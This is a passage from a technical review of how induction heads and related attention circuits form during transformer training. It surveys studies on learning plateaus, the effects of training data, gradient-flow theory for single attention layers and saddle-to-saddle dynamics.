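- Finally, the loss dropped quickly as they began to count pairs, with the attention patterns of an induction circuit.

Edelman and colleagues identified the stages both from the loss and by comparing the networks' predictions with those of each method. The middle stage needs only uniform pooling, which a single attention layer can do. One-layer networks reached this stage but did not get past it, even when trained eight times as long. Adding MLPs or changing how the network encoded positions did not get them further.

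A further experiment used two-token chains in which both tokens were about equally common in the long run, so token frequencies carried almost no information, but the order still depended on the chain. Networks trained on this data learned pair counting much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain, and had no long plateau. Token counting therefore seems to delay pair counting, although the new data may also have made pairs easier to learn for other reasons.

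A simplified two-layer model without softmaxes suggests how the delay could arise. In the first gradient step, the second layer starts to match identical tokens, but the gradient pushes the first layer most strongly towards the current position instead of the previous one. The first layer comes to favour the previous position only in the second step. When token frequencies are uninformative, the strong early push disappears. This may explain the difference from Reddy's results. Guessing among the labels in the input trains a classifier that the final circuit also uses, whereas learning to count tokens favours a first layer that attends to the wrong position. The simplified model spends little or no time at the token-counting stage, so it explains the direction of early learning better than the length of the plateau.

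The same analysis predicts that, shortly before the final drop, the first layer favours positions one, three and five tokens back over those two and four back, and the transformers show this too. Some two-token chains tend to repeat the current token and others tend to switch. When the current token is A, the token three places after an earlier A is a weak clue to what comes next in both kinds of chain. The token two places after it is a clue in chains that repeat but misleads in chains that switch, so on average the first layer gains little from looking two tokens back. The copy head therefore seems to develop from a broader pattern in which only the position one token back is useful in the end.

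### Several drops instead of one

If training can plateau at each partial solution, a task with several partial solutions should produce several jumps. Edelman and colleagues saw this when they made the next token depend on the previous two. A network with three heads in each layer moved from uniform predictions to predictions based on counts of single tokens, then pairs, then triples.

In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained a network on a task that copying cannot solve and saw several jumps. The task has 64 classes of items, 32 labels and three rules for assigning labels to classes. Each input contains four labelled items that follow one of the rules, then a query item that usually isn't among them. The network has to work out which rule applies and remember what label that rule gives the query. A two-layer network with one attention head per layer went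 through three phases.

| Accuracy | First layer | Second layer | Information used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–40% | Query attends to itself | Query attends to itself | The query alone |
| About 75% | Query attends to the labels | Query attends to itself | The query and the labels, but not which item each label belongs to |
| 100% | Each label attends to the item before it | Query attends to the labels | The query and the item-label pairs |

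In the last phase, the first layer joins each label to its item, as a copy head does. When Minegishi and colleagues reduced the task to one rule and always included the query's class in the input, an ordinary induction circuit formed in a single jump.

The middle phase works partly by elimination. Suppose there are only two rules, and each gives $K$ classes $K$ different labels. The query then has two possible labels. If one of them already belongs to another item in the input, the answer must be the other. The four labels in the input come from the $K-1$ labels that are not the answer, so this happens with probability $4/(K-1)$. Guessing in the remaining cases gives an accuracy of

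$$\frac12\left(1+\frac{4}{K-1}\right)$$

The predicted accuracy from elimination is 79% for 8 classes, 63% for 16 and 56% for 32. Networks restricted to the middle phase's attention patterns matched these predictions closely. As the number of classes $K$ grows, elimination gains almost nothing over guessing. In the main task, networks with 128 or 256 classes skipped the middle phase, so the number of jumps depends on which partial solutions improve enough on guessing to be learned.

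Minegishi and colleagues also trained networks that were restricted from the start to the attention patterns of one phase. Networks with the patterns of the first or second phase levelled off at that phase's accuracy, while those with the final patterns went straight to 100%. So the full network passes through the earlier phases because it has to find the right attention patterns itself, not because it needs those phases to learn the final solution.

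With two or more heads per layer, accuracy rose smoothly instead of in steps. In a two-head network, one head used only the query, while the other went on to form the circuit that uses whole pairs. The second head's attention still changed abruptly, but the accuracy curve did not show it. More heads do not always hide the jump, since Singh and colleagues' network had eight per layer and still had a clear plateau.

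### From small networks to language models

Intervening in a small network can establish what causes the delay in that network. It can also refute a claim that some ingredient is always necessary, as experiments with linear attention did for the softmax. Applying the results to a language model requires more evidence, because the small tasks leave out most of what a language model is learning at the same time.

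In several of these tasks, the circuit provides nearly all the remaining reduction in loss, so the loss stays flat until the circuit forms. In language models, the circuit causes only a bump in the loss curve, because the loss is also falling for other reasons. The length of a plateau in a small network is therefore a poor guide to how many tokens a language model needs to form the circuit. In the small experiments, some partial solutions help the circuit form and others hinder it, but it is unclear which partial solution matters most in ordinary text, where token frequencies, memorized word pairs and many other regularities are all useful.

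Language models also have many more possible circuits than these small models. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, found that when a simplified transformer can solve a task in several ways, its starting weights determine which circuit it learns, with sharp boundaries between the weights that lead to each circuit. They proved that a network starting with weights of a certain restricted form keeps that form throughout training, which lets them describe its learning with a few numbers. They observed ordinary networks moving towards this form in experiments, but did not prove that they do. A theory of which circuit forms first would also not describe the rest of pretraining, during which, as Xu found, different heads can take over the same function.

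There is some direct evidence from larger models, but it is more limited. In GPT2-XL, a trained 48-layer language model, Minegishi and colleagues found that labels attend to their examples mostly in early layers and the query attends to the labels mostly in later ones, the same order as in their small network. But they averaged attention over all the heads in each layer, which cannot show that the model uses the same circuit or learned it in the same phases. Gopalani and Hu found nearly parallel vectors early in the training of Pythia and OLMo-2 models. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, the average similarity was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. They did not alter attention in these models, so it remains unknown whether slow attention learning is the cause there too.

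In a pretraining experiment, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that induction heads still developed when researchers masked 95% of the training samples in the 100-step window where the heads normally emerge. This makes it unlikely that a few special samples in that window set off the change, but it does not identify which part of the circuit was delaying the others. Clamping could test that more directly. Singh and colleagues estimate that each clamped iteration takes about three times as much computation as measuring a saved snapshot, and they expect the method could be feasible in large models if the separate parts learn as quickly there as they do in small ones.

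## Experiments on the training data

An induction head is useful only if patterns in a text recur, so the training data should affect whether and when a model builds one. An early test of this kind is *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022). As in Reddy's task, a network could label an item, here an image, either by using labelled examples in the input or by memorizing each class's label. According to Aoyama and colleagues' summary, three properties of the data favoured using the examples over memorizing: burstiness (items recur in clusters), variation among the images within a class, and classes whose membership changes. Only a Zipfian distribution, in which a few labels are very common and most are rare, led to both kinds of learning at once.

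Burstiness combines how often a token recurs with how often the same token follows it when it does. These two properties can vary separately in language data. Aoyama and colleagues studied both in next-token prediction, along with the amount of text a model sees at each training step.

### A formula for when induction heads form

They trained GPT-2-style models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text. They varied the batch size $B$, which is the number of sequences per training step, and the context size $C$, which is the length of each sequence in tokens. For each run, they plotted the highest induction score of any head, fitted three straight segments to the curve, and took the first bend as the formation step. With six Pythia models added, this gave 35 models. The number of steps $U$ before induction heads begin to form was roughly

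$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

The table compares this formula with averages over three runs of the smallest model.

| Batch size | Context size | Steps, formula | Steps, observed | Tokens, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 127 million |
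| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 426 million |

Larger batches and longer contexts make induction heads form earlier when time is counted in steps, but later when it is counted in tokens. Each step uses $BC$ tokens, so the number of tokens at formation is

$$N = UBC = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

Doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps before the heads form by 23%. Since each step uses twice as many tokens, the total number of tokens rises by 55%. The fitted exponents imply that formation depends on both the amount of text seen and the number of weight updates. If only the amount of text mattered, doubling the batch would halve the steps, and if only the number of updates mattered, the steps would not change. A threshold stated in tokens therefore holds only for one training setup.

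The correlation of 0.986 makes the formula look more precise than it is. The correlation is between predicted and observed token counts, and both contain the factor $BC$, which varies greatly between runs. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to four fifths of the models and predicted the formation step in the rest, it explained between 77% and 93% of the variation.

It also seems to overstate the benefit of very long contexts. It predicts that going from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens should cut the steps by 35%, but the observed cut was only about 11%. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that extra text per step eventually stops helping, while a longer context makes the right position harder to find. They cite a recall task studied by Zucchet and co-workers in which longer contexts delayed learning. There may also be a delay at the largest context sizes in some of Aoyama and colleagues' runs,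 but they don't know whether harder retrieval causes it.

Model size had no detectable effect. Adding it to the formula gave it an exponent of −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.130 to 0.125. The interval is wide enough that a model 100 times larger could need anything from 45% fewer steps to 78% more.

Very small models seem to form induction heads more slowly. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* reports retraining the four smallest Pythia models with their standard settings, including the same batch and context size. The strongest induction head finished forming near step 2,000 in the 14-million-parameter model, 1,200 at 31 million, 1,000 at 70 million and 800 at 160 million. These steps should be later than the formula's figure of roughly 390, which is for the start of formation, but they should not differ so much if size were irrelevant. Two of these models are smaller than any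 that Aoyama and colleagues used, so their result is best read as showing no large effect of size between 50 million and 7 billion parameters.

### How often and how reliably pairs repeat

Aoyama and colleagues define two measures of repetition. Frequency is the share of positions whose token has already occurred in the sequence. Reliability is the share of those positions at which the next token also followed an earlier occurrence of the same token. In A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 4/10. B follows A both times and F follows E both times, but the second B is followed by E instead of C, and the second F ends the sequence. The reliability is therefore 2/4.

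They generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of web text, set both quantities in the second half of each 64-token sequence, and trained 60 models on different combinations. The models that formed induction heads were clearly separated from those that didn't by a boundary of roughly

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

On this line, the fitted induction score of the best head is one half. Reaching it requires a reliability of about 0.37 if 10% of tokens are repeats, and about 0.89 if only 1% are. Reliability matters more than frequency. Induction heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not with the values swapped, even though the text contained just as many repeated pairs. This makes sense because at a reliability of 0.1, a head that copied the earlier continuation would be wrong nine times out of ten.

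The boundary does not apply directly to ordinary text. In 64-token stretches of the web text from the main experiments, the average frequency is 0.17 and the average reliability is 0.07, whereas the formula requires a reliability of about 0.30. Models with a 64-token context nevertheless formed induction heads on this text, probably because repetition in real text is concentrated in names, set phrases and code, where copying is much more reliable than average. In the artificial text, every token is equally likely to be repeated.

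Aoyama and colleagues also varied the repetition in real text by changing the share of 64-token training sequences that contained at least one repeated pair. At 30%, no induction heads formed. Above 30%, more repetition made the induction score rise faster and further but did not clearly change when the rise began. With only seven usable runs, they could easily have missed an effect on timing. Even so, the results suggest that repetition mainly determines whether induction heads form and how strong they become, while batch and context size have more effect on when they start to form.

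Other features of the language matter mostly near the boundary. In artificial languages with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only if the words fell into categories and had Zipfian frequencies, which is similar to Chan and colleagues' result. When frequency and reliability were both 0.9, neither feature was necessary, but the next word still had to depend on the current one. This requirement is uncertain, because some models trained on languages without this dependence copied successfully even though their heads had low attention scores.

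### Which samples matter, and when

These experiments change the whole dataset. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* instead estimates how much each training sample contributes to one head. Its tool is the influence function, which predicts how giving a sample slightly more weight in training would change some quantity $f$:

$$I(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \mathcal{L}(z)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(z)$ is the loss on sample $z$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. For induction heads, $f$ measures how strongly the head promotes the correct token on repeated random sequences. The calculation uses only the induction head's weights, so it leaves out a sample's indirect effects through the copy head.

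The most influential tenth of the samples account for up to half of the total influence. Many of them are highly repetitive text, such as XML, LaTeX, database entries and meaningless repeated strings. In retraining experiments, removing the most influential samples, at most a tenth of those in the period under study, delayed or weakened the head, and duplicating them sped up its formation. Removing or duplicating random samples had little effect. The number of repeated pairs does not fully explain the influence ranking, since inserting other samples matched for repeated pairs and triples, subject area and predictability sped up the head's formation less.

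The influential samples are spread evenly over the training steps, although the head forms suddenly. In one test on the 14-million-parameter model, the researchers replaced the influential samples in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential samples from earlier or later in training. All the replacements worked better than random ones.

Induction heads still developed in the test that masked a random 95% of the samples. The head's score rose noticeably, but that doesn't mean that the head formed fully. The result is also less surprising than it sounds, because masking samples at random is similar to training with a batch one twentieth the size. By Aoyama and colleagues' formula, that would only roughly triple the number of steps needed. The remaining samples also contain the same proportion of repetitive text as before, so the test doesn't show that the head could form without repetitive data.

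Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, argue that a sample's influence depends on when the model sees it. They measure influence at each stage of training by sampling many sets of weights close to the current ones. If weights with lower loss on one sample also tend to have lower loss on another, training on the first should help with the second. They define influence as the negative of the covariance between the two losses, so a negative value means that one sample helps the other.

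They predict that influence peaks when a model is between two solutions. Suppose the sampled weights use the new solution with probability $p$ and the old one with probability $1-p$, and switching changes the losses on samples $i$ and $j$ by $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$. The switch then adds

$$p(1-p)\,\Delta_i\,\Delta_j$$

to the covariance. This term is largest at $p = 1/2$ and vanishes when all the weights use the same solution. The prediction comes from Bayesian theory, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the link to ordinary gradient training remains a theoretical gap.

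In a small network that learned the features of animals and plants, the influence of one example on another changed sign during training. Training on "dog" helped with "sparrow" while the network was learning to tell animals from plants, then hurt once it began to separate mammals from birds. The language experiment used a 14-million-parameter Pythia model, saved every 100 steps during training. The influence of repeated tokens on one another rose sharply as the induction heads formed, starting just after the heads' scores began to rise. In a separate intervention, giving induction patterns more weight as the circuit began to form sped up its formation significantly more than doing so earlier.

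The two sets of results don't really conflict, because the experiments varied different things. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* examined where useful samples lie in the training data. In a well-mixed corpus, any 100 steps will contain about the same mixture, so we would expect the useful samples to be spread evenly. The replacement test changed where the samples came from but always gave them to the model during the same 100 steps. Lee and colleagues changed when the model received the extra training signal. Useful data can therefore be spread evenly through training while the model's ability to learn from it changes.

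They do conflict if *Mechanistic Data Attribution*'s description of the process as "steady accumulation" means that an example counts equally whenever the model sees it. Lee and colleagues' intervention is evidence against that, and so is one result in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* itself. Spreading extra natural samples over steps 900 to 1,400 worked better than inserting them all right after step 900, before the score's steep rise from about step 1,200. The paper attributes this to smoother training, and large amounts of synthetic data showed the opposite pattern, so the result is only weak support for a sensitive period. Still, if the mixture of data stays the same while the head forms suddenly, the suddenness has to come from changes in the model.

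### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested what happens when training does not reward copying. Their method, HAPAX, is named after the linguistic term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The model reads ordinary text, but the loss ignores any token that completes a pair already seen in the context. In A B C A B, the model still reads the second B, but its prediction of that token does not count toward the loss. The researchers trained two models with 1 billion parameters on 41.7 billion tokens, one with the ordinary loss and one with HAPAX, which excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss.

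HAPAX leaves a token out of the loss only if copying would have predicted it correctly, so copying an earlier continuation gives the wrong answer at every position that still counts. This penalizes copying as well as removing the reward for it. In Aoyama and colleagues' terms, tokens still repeat but the reliability is zero, so by their boundary induction heads should not form.

Induction heads mostly did not form in the HAPAX model. Only one head reached an induction score above 0.8, and it took 1,800 steps to develop. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads passed that score, with a sudden rise early in training. Of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest scores, six made the correct token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy and the HAPAX model with 13.3%. A third model, whose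 loss ignored the same number of tokens chosen at random, reached 93.5%, so the drop in accuracy depends on which tokens the loss ignores.

Şahin and colleagues suggest that some matching survives because copy heads have other uses, such as joining fragments of words. To test whether later heads can use this information without training, they ran the ordinary model at step 5,000, took the output of an early layer containing copy heads, and inserted it into the same model with its random starting weights. The highest induction score among the untrained later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three heads that responded most were among the top five induction heads at the end of ordinary training. The effect is small, but it suggests that the starting weights already favour certain heads, and that part of the circuit could develop without any reward for induction.

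They also describe concurrent work by Wang and Murfet, who sped up, delayed or prevented induction in a 3-million-parameter language model by changing how much particular tokens count in training.

The HAPAX model still learned other tasks from examples in its input. Şahin and colleagues tested both models on 34 tasks that require producing an answer instead of copying one, with five worked examples for each task. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", for instance, the model should answer "Cairo". Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the correct one often appears among the examples by chance. The researchers therefore also ran a version that excluded such examples.

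| Tasks | Ordinary model | HAPAX model | Ordinary model, answer excluded | HAPAX model, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Sentence-level (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |

When the answer was excluded from the examples, both models began to improve at about the same point in training. The ordinary model's large advantage on sentence-level tasks depended on answers that appeared in the examples. Any copied answer is wrong in this version of the test, which favours a model trained not to copy, so the HAPAX model's lead in the last two columns doesn't prove that it learns better from examples in general. Accuracy is also low on many tasks, so the experiment provides little evidence about harder kinds of in-context learning. A comparison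 at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

These results count against the idea that a model must suddenly form induction heads before it can learn other tasks in context. They also change how to interpret the best-known measure of the sudden change, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In the ordinary model, this difference jumps when Şahin and colleagues average over all text. When they keep only cases where copying could predict neither token, there is no jump, and the ordinary and HAPAX models are statistically indistinguishable. The jump that Olsson and colleagues saw therefore mainly reflects copying. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* makes the causal claim that data which strengthens induction heads also improves in-context learning. This claim rests on a very similar difference in loss, so much of the improvement is probably better copying.

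## Gradient-descent theory for a single attention layer

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) shows how gradient descent alone can produce a sudden change in a single attention layer that has to find one useful position, roughly the job of a copy head. The model has only two numbers that change during training, yet its loss stays flat for a long time and then drops.

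### Two numbers that speed each other up

Each input is a sequence of $T$ random vectors $x_1,\dots,x_T$. Each vector has $d$ independent normal components with variance $1/d$. The target is $y^*=W^*x_T$, where $W^*$ is a fixed matrix, so only the last vector matters and the rest are noise. The model predicts

$$y = W\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{softmax}(a)_t\,x_t$$

and has to learn both the matrix $W$ and the scores $a_t$. The scores belong to positions and do not depend on the vectors there.

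Zucchet and colleagues assume gradient flow on the average loss over all possible inputs, uniform attention and $W=0$ at the start, columns of length one in $W^*$, and large $T$ and $d$. Under these assumptions, the irrelevant positions always have equal scores and $W$ is always a multiple of $W^*$. Two numbers then describe the whole model. The output weight $w$ measures how far $W$ has moved towards $W^*$, and ends at $\sqrt d$. The score gap $\Delta a$ is the last position's score minus the score of any other position. The attention on the last position is

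$$\alpha=\frac{1}{1+(T-1)e^{-\Delta a}}$$

which starts at $1/T$. Gradient flow gives

$$\dot w=\frac1d\left[\alpha(\sqrt d-\alpha w)-\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{T-1}\,w\right]$$

$$\dot{\Delta a}=\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)\,w}{d}\left[\sqrt d-\alpha w+\frac{1-\alpha}{T-1}\,w\right]$$

In each pair of square brackets, the last term comes from the noise and the rest from the useful vector. At the start, $w$ grows very slowly because the model gives the useful vector only $1/T$ of its attention. The score gap doesn't grow at all, because its growth rate has $w$ as a factor and $w$ is zero. Once $w$ has grown a little, attending to the last position starts to reduce the loss, so the gap opens. The added attention gives $w$ a clearer signal, so $w$ and the gap speed up each other's growth. Singh and colleagues' problem of three multiplied vectors has the same mutual dependence, but here the softmax strengthens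 it.

Close to the start, both equations become simple. With $\lambda=1/(\sqrt d\,T)$, they are

$$\dot w=\lambda(1+\Delta a),\qquad \dot{\Delta a}=\lambda w$$

and their solution is $w=\sinh(\lambda t)$ and $\Delta a=\cosh(\lambda t)-1$. At first $w$ is about $\lambda t$ and $\Delta a$ only about $(\lambda t)^2/2$, so the output weight leads. Later, both grow in proportion to $e^{\lambda t}$.

### How long the plateau lasts

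The loss starts at $1/2$. With the solution above, it is approximately

$$L\approx\tfrac12\left[1-\lambda\sinh(2\lambda t)\right]$$

The loss has fallen by a fraction $\varepsilon$ when $\sinh(2\lambda t)=\varepsilon/\lambda$. Since $\sinh$ of a large number is about half its exponential, the time this takes is

$$T_\varepsilon\approx\frac{\sqrt d\,T}{2}\ln\left(\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T\right)$$

apart from a factor of 2 inside the logarithm, which appears in the paper's appendix but not in its main formula.

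For $d=64$ and $T=512$, $\sqrt d\,T$ is 4,096, so the loss should take $2{,}048\times\ln 3{,}277$, or about 16,600 time units, to fall by 80%. Doubling the sequence length to 1,024 raises this to about 36,000. With the extra factor of 2 inside the logarithm, the figures would be about 18,000 and 38,800.

In simulations of the two equations, Zucchet and colleagues found plateaus of about $1.51\,T^{0.99}d^{0.49}$, which gives only 5,600 and 11,100 for the same two cases. The formula therefore gets the scaling about right but makes the plateau roughly three times too long. The reason is that the simplified equations let attention grow like $1+\Delta a$, while the softmax makes it grow like $e^{\Delta a}$. Keeping the exponential, for as long as $\alpha$ is small, gives $\dot w=\lambda e^{\Delta a}$ and $\dot{\Delta a}=\lambda we^{\Delta a}$. Dividing one by the other shows that $\Delta a=w^2/2$,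 so the plateau lasts about

$$\frac1\lambda\int_0^\infty e^{-w^2/2}\,dw=\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\,\sqrt d\,T\approx1.25\,\sqrt d\,T$$

or 5,100 time units in the first case, close to the simulations. There is no logarithm, which is why doubling $T$ almost exactly doubles the simulated plateau.

This version also shows how little changes before the drop. Halfway through the plateau, attention on the last position has risen only from 0.20% to 0.25%. At 90% of the plateau, it is still below 0.8%, and the loss has fallen by about 0.3%. The same equations hold throughout, including during the drop.

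If attention is clamped to be perfect from the start, the equations predict $\dot w=(\sqrt d-w)/d$, so $w$ approaches its final value exponentially, with a time constant of 64 and no plateau. If $w$ is instead clamped at its final value, they predict that the score gap still takes about $T=512$ time units to open, with nearly all the improvement at the end. Gopalani and Hu found the same asymmetry when they froze finished parts of their network, but that network had no softmax, so the cause may be different.

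### The output layer has to move first

Attention is learned slowly in this model, partly because the output weight has to be learned first. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, studied whether this order can be reversed, with attention learned before the output weight. Their network has one head, with an attention score and an output weight for each of $d$ symbols. It has to decide whether a string of any length contains one particular symbol.

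If only the attention or only the output layer is trained, the loss provably stays above a fixed positive value for at least one choice of the symbol. The same is true if the attention takes one gradient step, starting from uniform attention, and the output layer is then trained as well as possible. Taking one step on the output layer, then one large step on the attention, then training the output layer again brings the loss as close to zero as desired. The gradient for attention depends on differences between the output weights, so it carries no information about where to attend until the output layer begins to separate the right symbol from the others.

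They also tried these training orders on other tasks, two of which are shown here with $d=50$. The second is close to induction. The network must continue a pair of tokens seen earlier, and a fixed first layer already provides each position with the identity of the previous token.

| Training order | Accuracy, finding a symbol | Accuracy, continuing a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both layers together | 100% | 100% |
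| Attention only | 50% | 2% |
| Output layer only | 86% | 16% |
| One attention step, then output layer | 76% | 26% |
| One output step, one attention step, then output layer | 100% | 100% |

So even when the copy head's work was done in advance, the matching step could not come first. The order mattered less in a task that required detecting two symbols at once, for which the network had four heads. Training attention alone reached 94% on this task, compared with 93% for the three-step order and 99% for joint training. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that with several heads, some of the random initial output weights already separate a useful symbol. Wide transformers may therefore depend less on this order.

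The proof that the three-step order works assumes zero initial weights, and all the proofs merge the query and key matrices into a single vector of scores. They also update the layers one at a time, whereas normal training updates both at every step. But in joint training on the symbol task, the output weights did separate before attention moved noticeably.

### Repetition, longer contexts and real transformers

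Repeating the useful vector within a sequence shortens the plateau in Zucchet and colleagues' model. If it appears at $B$ positions, it starts with $B/T$ of the attention instead of $1/T$, and the fitted plateau becomes

$$1.51\,T^{0.99}B^{-0.99}d^{0.49}$$

Four copies cut the wait to about a quarter.

Repetition across sequences helps in a less obvious way. Suppose that, with probability $p$, one particular vector replaces the last vector of a sequence. The fitted plateau is then

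$$2.15\left(\frac{\sqrt d\,T}{\sqrt{p^2d+(1-p)^2}}\right)^{1.02}$$

With $d=64$, the plateau is 17% shorter at $p=0.1$ and 76% shorter at $p=0.5$, even on test data without the repeated vector. The model quickly learns what to do with that vector, which makes attending to the last position useful. The extra attention then speeds up learning for all other vectors. Only the ratios are reliable, because at $p=0$ this law gives a plateau nearly twice as long as the first law does. The benefit is temporary, since training on such uneven data is slower in the long run.

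To see how much of this carries over, Zucchet and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with four heads per layer on a similar task. The useful vector could be anywhere in the sequence, and an extra input marked it. They used Adam, the standard optimizer for transformers, which adapts the step size for each weight. The loss still dropped suddenly, after about

$$0.76\,d^{1.29}T^{0.80}B^{-0.80}$$

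steps. Doubling the sequence length now multiplies the wait by 1.7 instead of 2, and doubling the dimension multiplies it by 2.4 instead of 1.4. In a one-layer network, the exponent of $T$ was 1.07 with plain stochastic gradient descent but 0.57 with Adam, which was up to almost a hundred times faster on the hardest versions. It fell to about 0.3 when the useful vector was always in the same place. The theory thus predicts the direction of these effects but not their size in a network trained the usual way.

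Associative recall is closer to what induction heads do. The input lists pairs of tokens and then repeats the first token of one pair, and the network must give its partner. In a four-layer transformer, the number of steps needed to reach 5% accuracy was about

$$0.55\,N_{\text{tokens}}^{0.79}\,N_{\text{pairs}}^{2.25}$$

where $N_{\text{tokens}}$ is the size of the vocabulary. Doubling the number of pairs makes the wait almost five times as long. The copying pattern formed in the third layer and the matching pattern in the fourth, at the same time, so there was only one drop. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that the exponent is above 2 because each pattern has to wait for the other, which a theory of one layer can't test. Repetition within the context made learning up to four times faster, and repetition across sequences up to twice as fast. With too much of it, the network learned shortcuts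 such as choosing the most frequent partner.

These results seem to contradict Aoyama and colleagues, whose language models formed induction heads in fewer steps when contexts were longer. The difference probably comes from the tasks. Here, each sequence provides one prediction to learn from, and without added repetition the useful token appears once. A longer stretch of ordinary text provides more predictions per step and usually more repeated tokens, so $B$ rises with $T$. A language model also predicts tokens near the start of a text. At the fifth position, uniform attention gives the previous token a weight of one fifth, so a copy head may get a much stronger early signal than $1/T$ suggests.

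### From saddle to saddle

A single plateau and drop can be one step in a longer series. Near a saddle point, the weights move away fastest along the direction in which the loss curves downwards most steeply. If they start at a small distance $\delta$ from the saddle in that direction and the distance grows at rate $\mu$, it reaches 1 after a time

$$t=\frac1\mu\ln\frac1\delta$$

The loss hardly changes for most of this time. If the weights then arrive near another saddle, they have to escape again, and the loss curve looks like a staircase. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

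Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, found that the number of steps can depend on how the attention weights are arranged. Each input gives $N$ examples $(x_n,y_n)$ of a linear rule that changes from sequence to sequence, then a query $x_q$ whose $y$ the model has to predict. With linear attention, the model needs only one summary of the examples, $\beta=\frac1N\sum_n y_nx_n$. In the first version, each head has a single matrix $U_i$ in place of separate queries and keys, and in the second it has separate vectors $k_i$ and $q_i$:

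$$\hat y=\sum_i v_i\,\beta^\top U_i\,x_q\qquad\text{or}\qquad\hat y=\sum_i v_i\,(\beta^\top k_i)(q_i^\top x_q)$$

With enough heads, the merged and separate versions can compute the same functions. But the merged version has only one saddle, at zero, and its loss drops once. The time to escape this saddle is proportional to $\ln(1/w_{\text{init}})$, where $w_{\text{init}}$ is the initial size of the weights. The separate version has $2^D$ fixed points for inputs of dimension $D$, and its loss drops up to $D$ times. At each drop, a head learns one more direction of the input data, starting with the direction of largest variance. In an experiment with four dimensions and variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the loss dropped four times.

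The separate version is also more sensitive to the initial weights. It multiplies three factors instead of two, so if all three have size $s$ and point in matching directions, $s$ grows at a rate proportional to $s^2$. The first wait is then inversely proportional to the initial $s$, so halving the initial weights doubles the wait. In the merged version, halving them only adds a constant to the wait.

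The analysis assumes normally distributed inputs, gradient flow and small initial weights, and it sets to zero some weights that the task doesn't need. Zhang and colleagues saw the same contrast between one drop and several in networks with a softmax, but did not derive it for those networks. The case with several drops is more relevant to real transformers because they keep queries and keys separate.

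*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) explains why large networks encounter such saddles. If a one-head network has reached its best solution, its head can be replaced by two heads with the same queries and keys, and value matrices that add up to the original, without changing the output. The gradient is still zero, so the larger network can get stuck at the smaller network's best solution. This point is usually a saddle, because making the two heads different could reduce the loss. Two identical heads also receive identical gradients, so they stay identical unless something separates them. Networks therefore tend to pass through solutions that need one head, then two, and so on. The results on fixed points and identical heads also apply to softmax attention, but the paper analyses how training moves between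 saddles only for simpler networks, including linear attention.

A saddle-to-saddle account with a softmax comes from Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Focus and Dilution*. They study a one-layer, one-head transformer on sequences in which the next token either repeats the current one or comes at random from a fixed distribution, with one token much more common than the rest. All the weights start close to zero, and learning goes through a cycle:

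- The embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) and the output weights grow along a single direction set by the token frequencies. Attention hardly changes, because its gradient vanishes when all weights are zero.
- The network reaches a saddle where it predicts the overall token frequencies whatever the input. From there only the attention weights can grow, and every token attends more and more to the most common one.
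- This shift in attention changes the embeddings, which weakens the preference for the common token.
- Small differences in frequency among the rarer tokens open a new direction for the embeddings, and the cycle begins again.

In an experiment with token frequencies of 75%, 19%, 5% and 1%, attention to the most common token rose between steps 350 and 550, after which the other tokens attended to it less. The same simplified network showed a similar rise and fall on two English datasets, WikiText and TinyStories. The theory assumes unlimited data and very long contexts, and its result on how the cycle restarts covers only three tokens. The network has no position information, so it could not form a copy head. It does provide a second, quite different setting in which attention starts to learn only after the layers around it.

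### Heads that first compete and then specialize

Zucchet and colleagues' equations describe one head, but a transformer layer has many, and they could all learn the same thing. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) trained one-layer transformers on sequences where each token depends on the previous 12, which are divided into three groups of four. The nearest group had the most influence and the farthest had the least. At step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the nearest group. By step 300, one head had moved to the middle group, and by step 1,000, each head attended to a different group.

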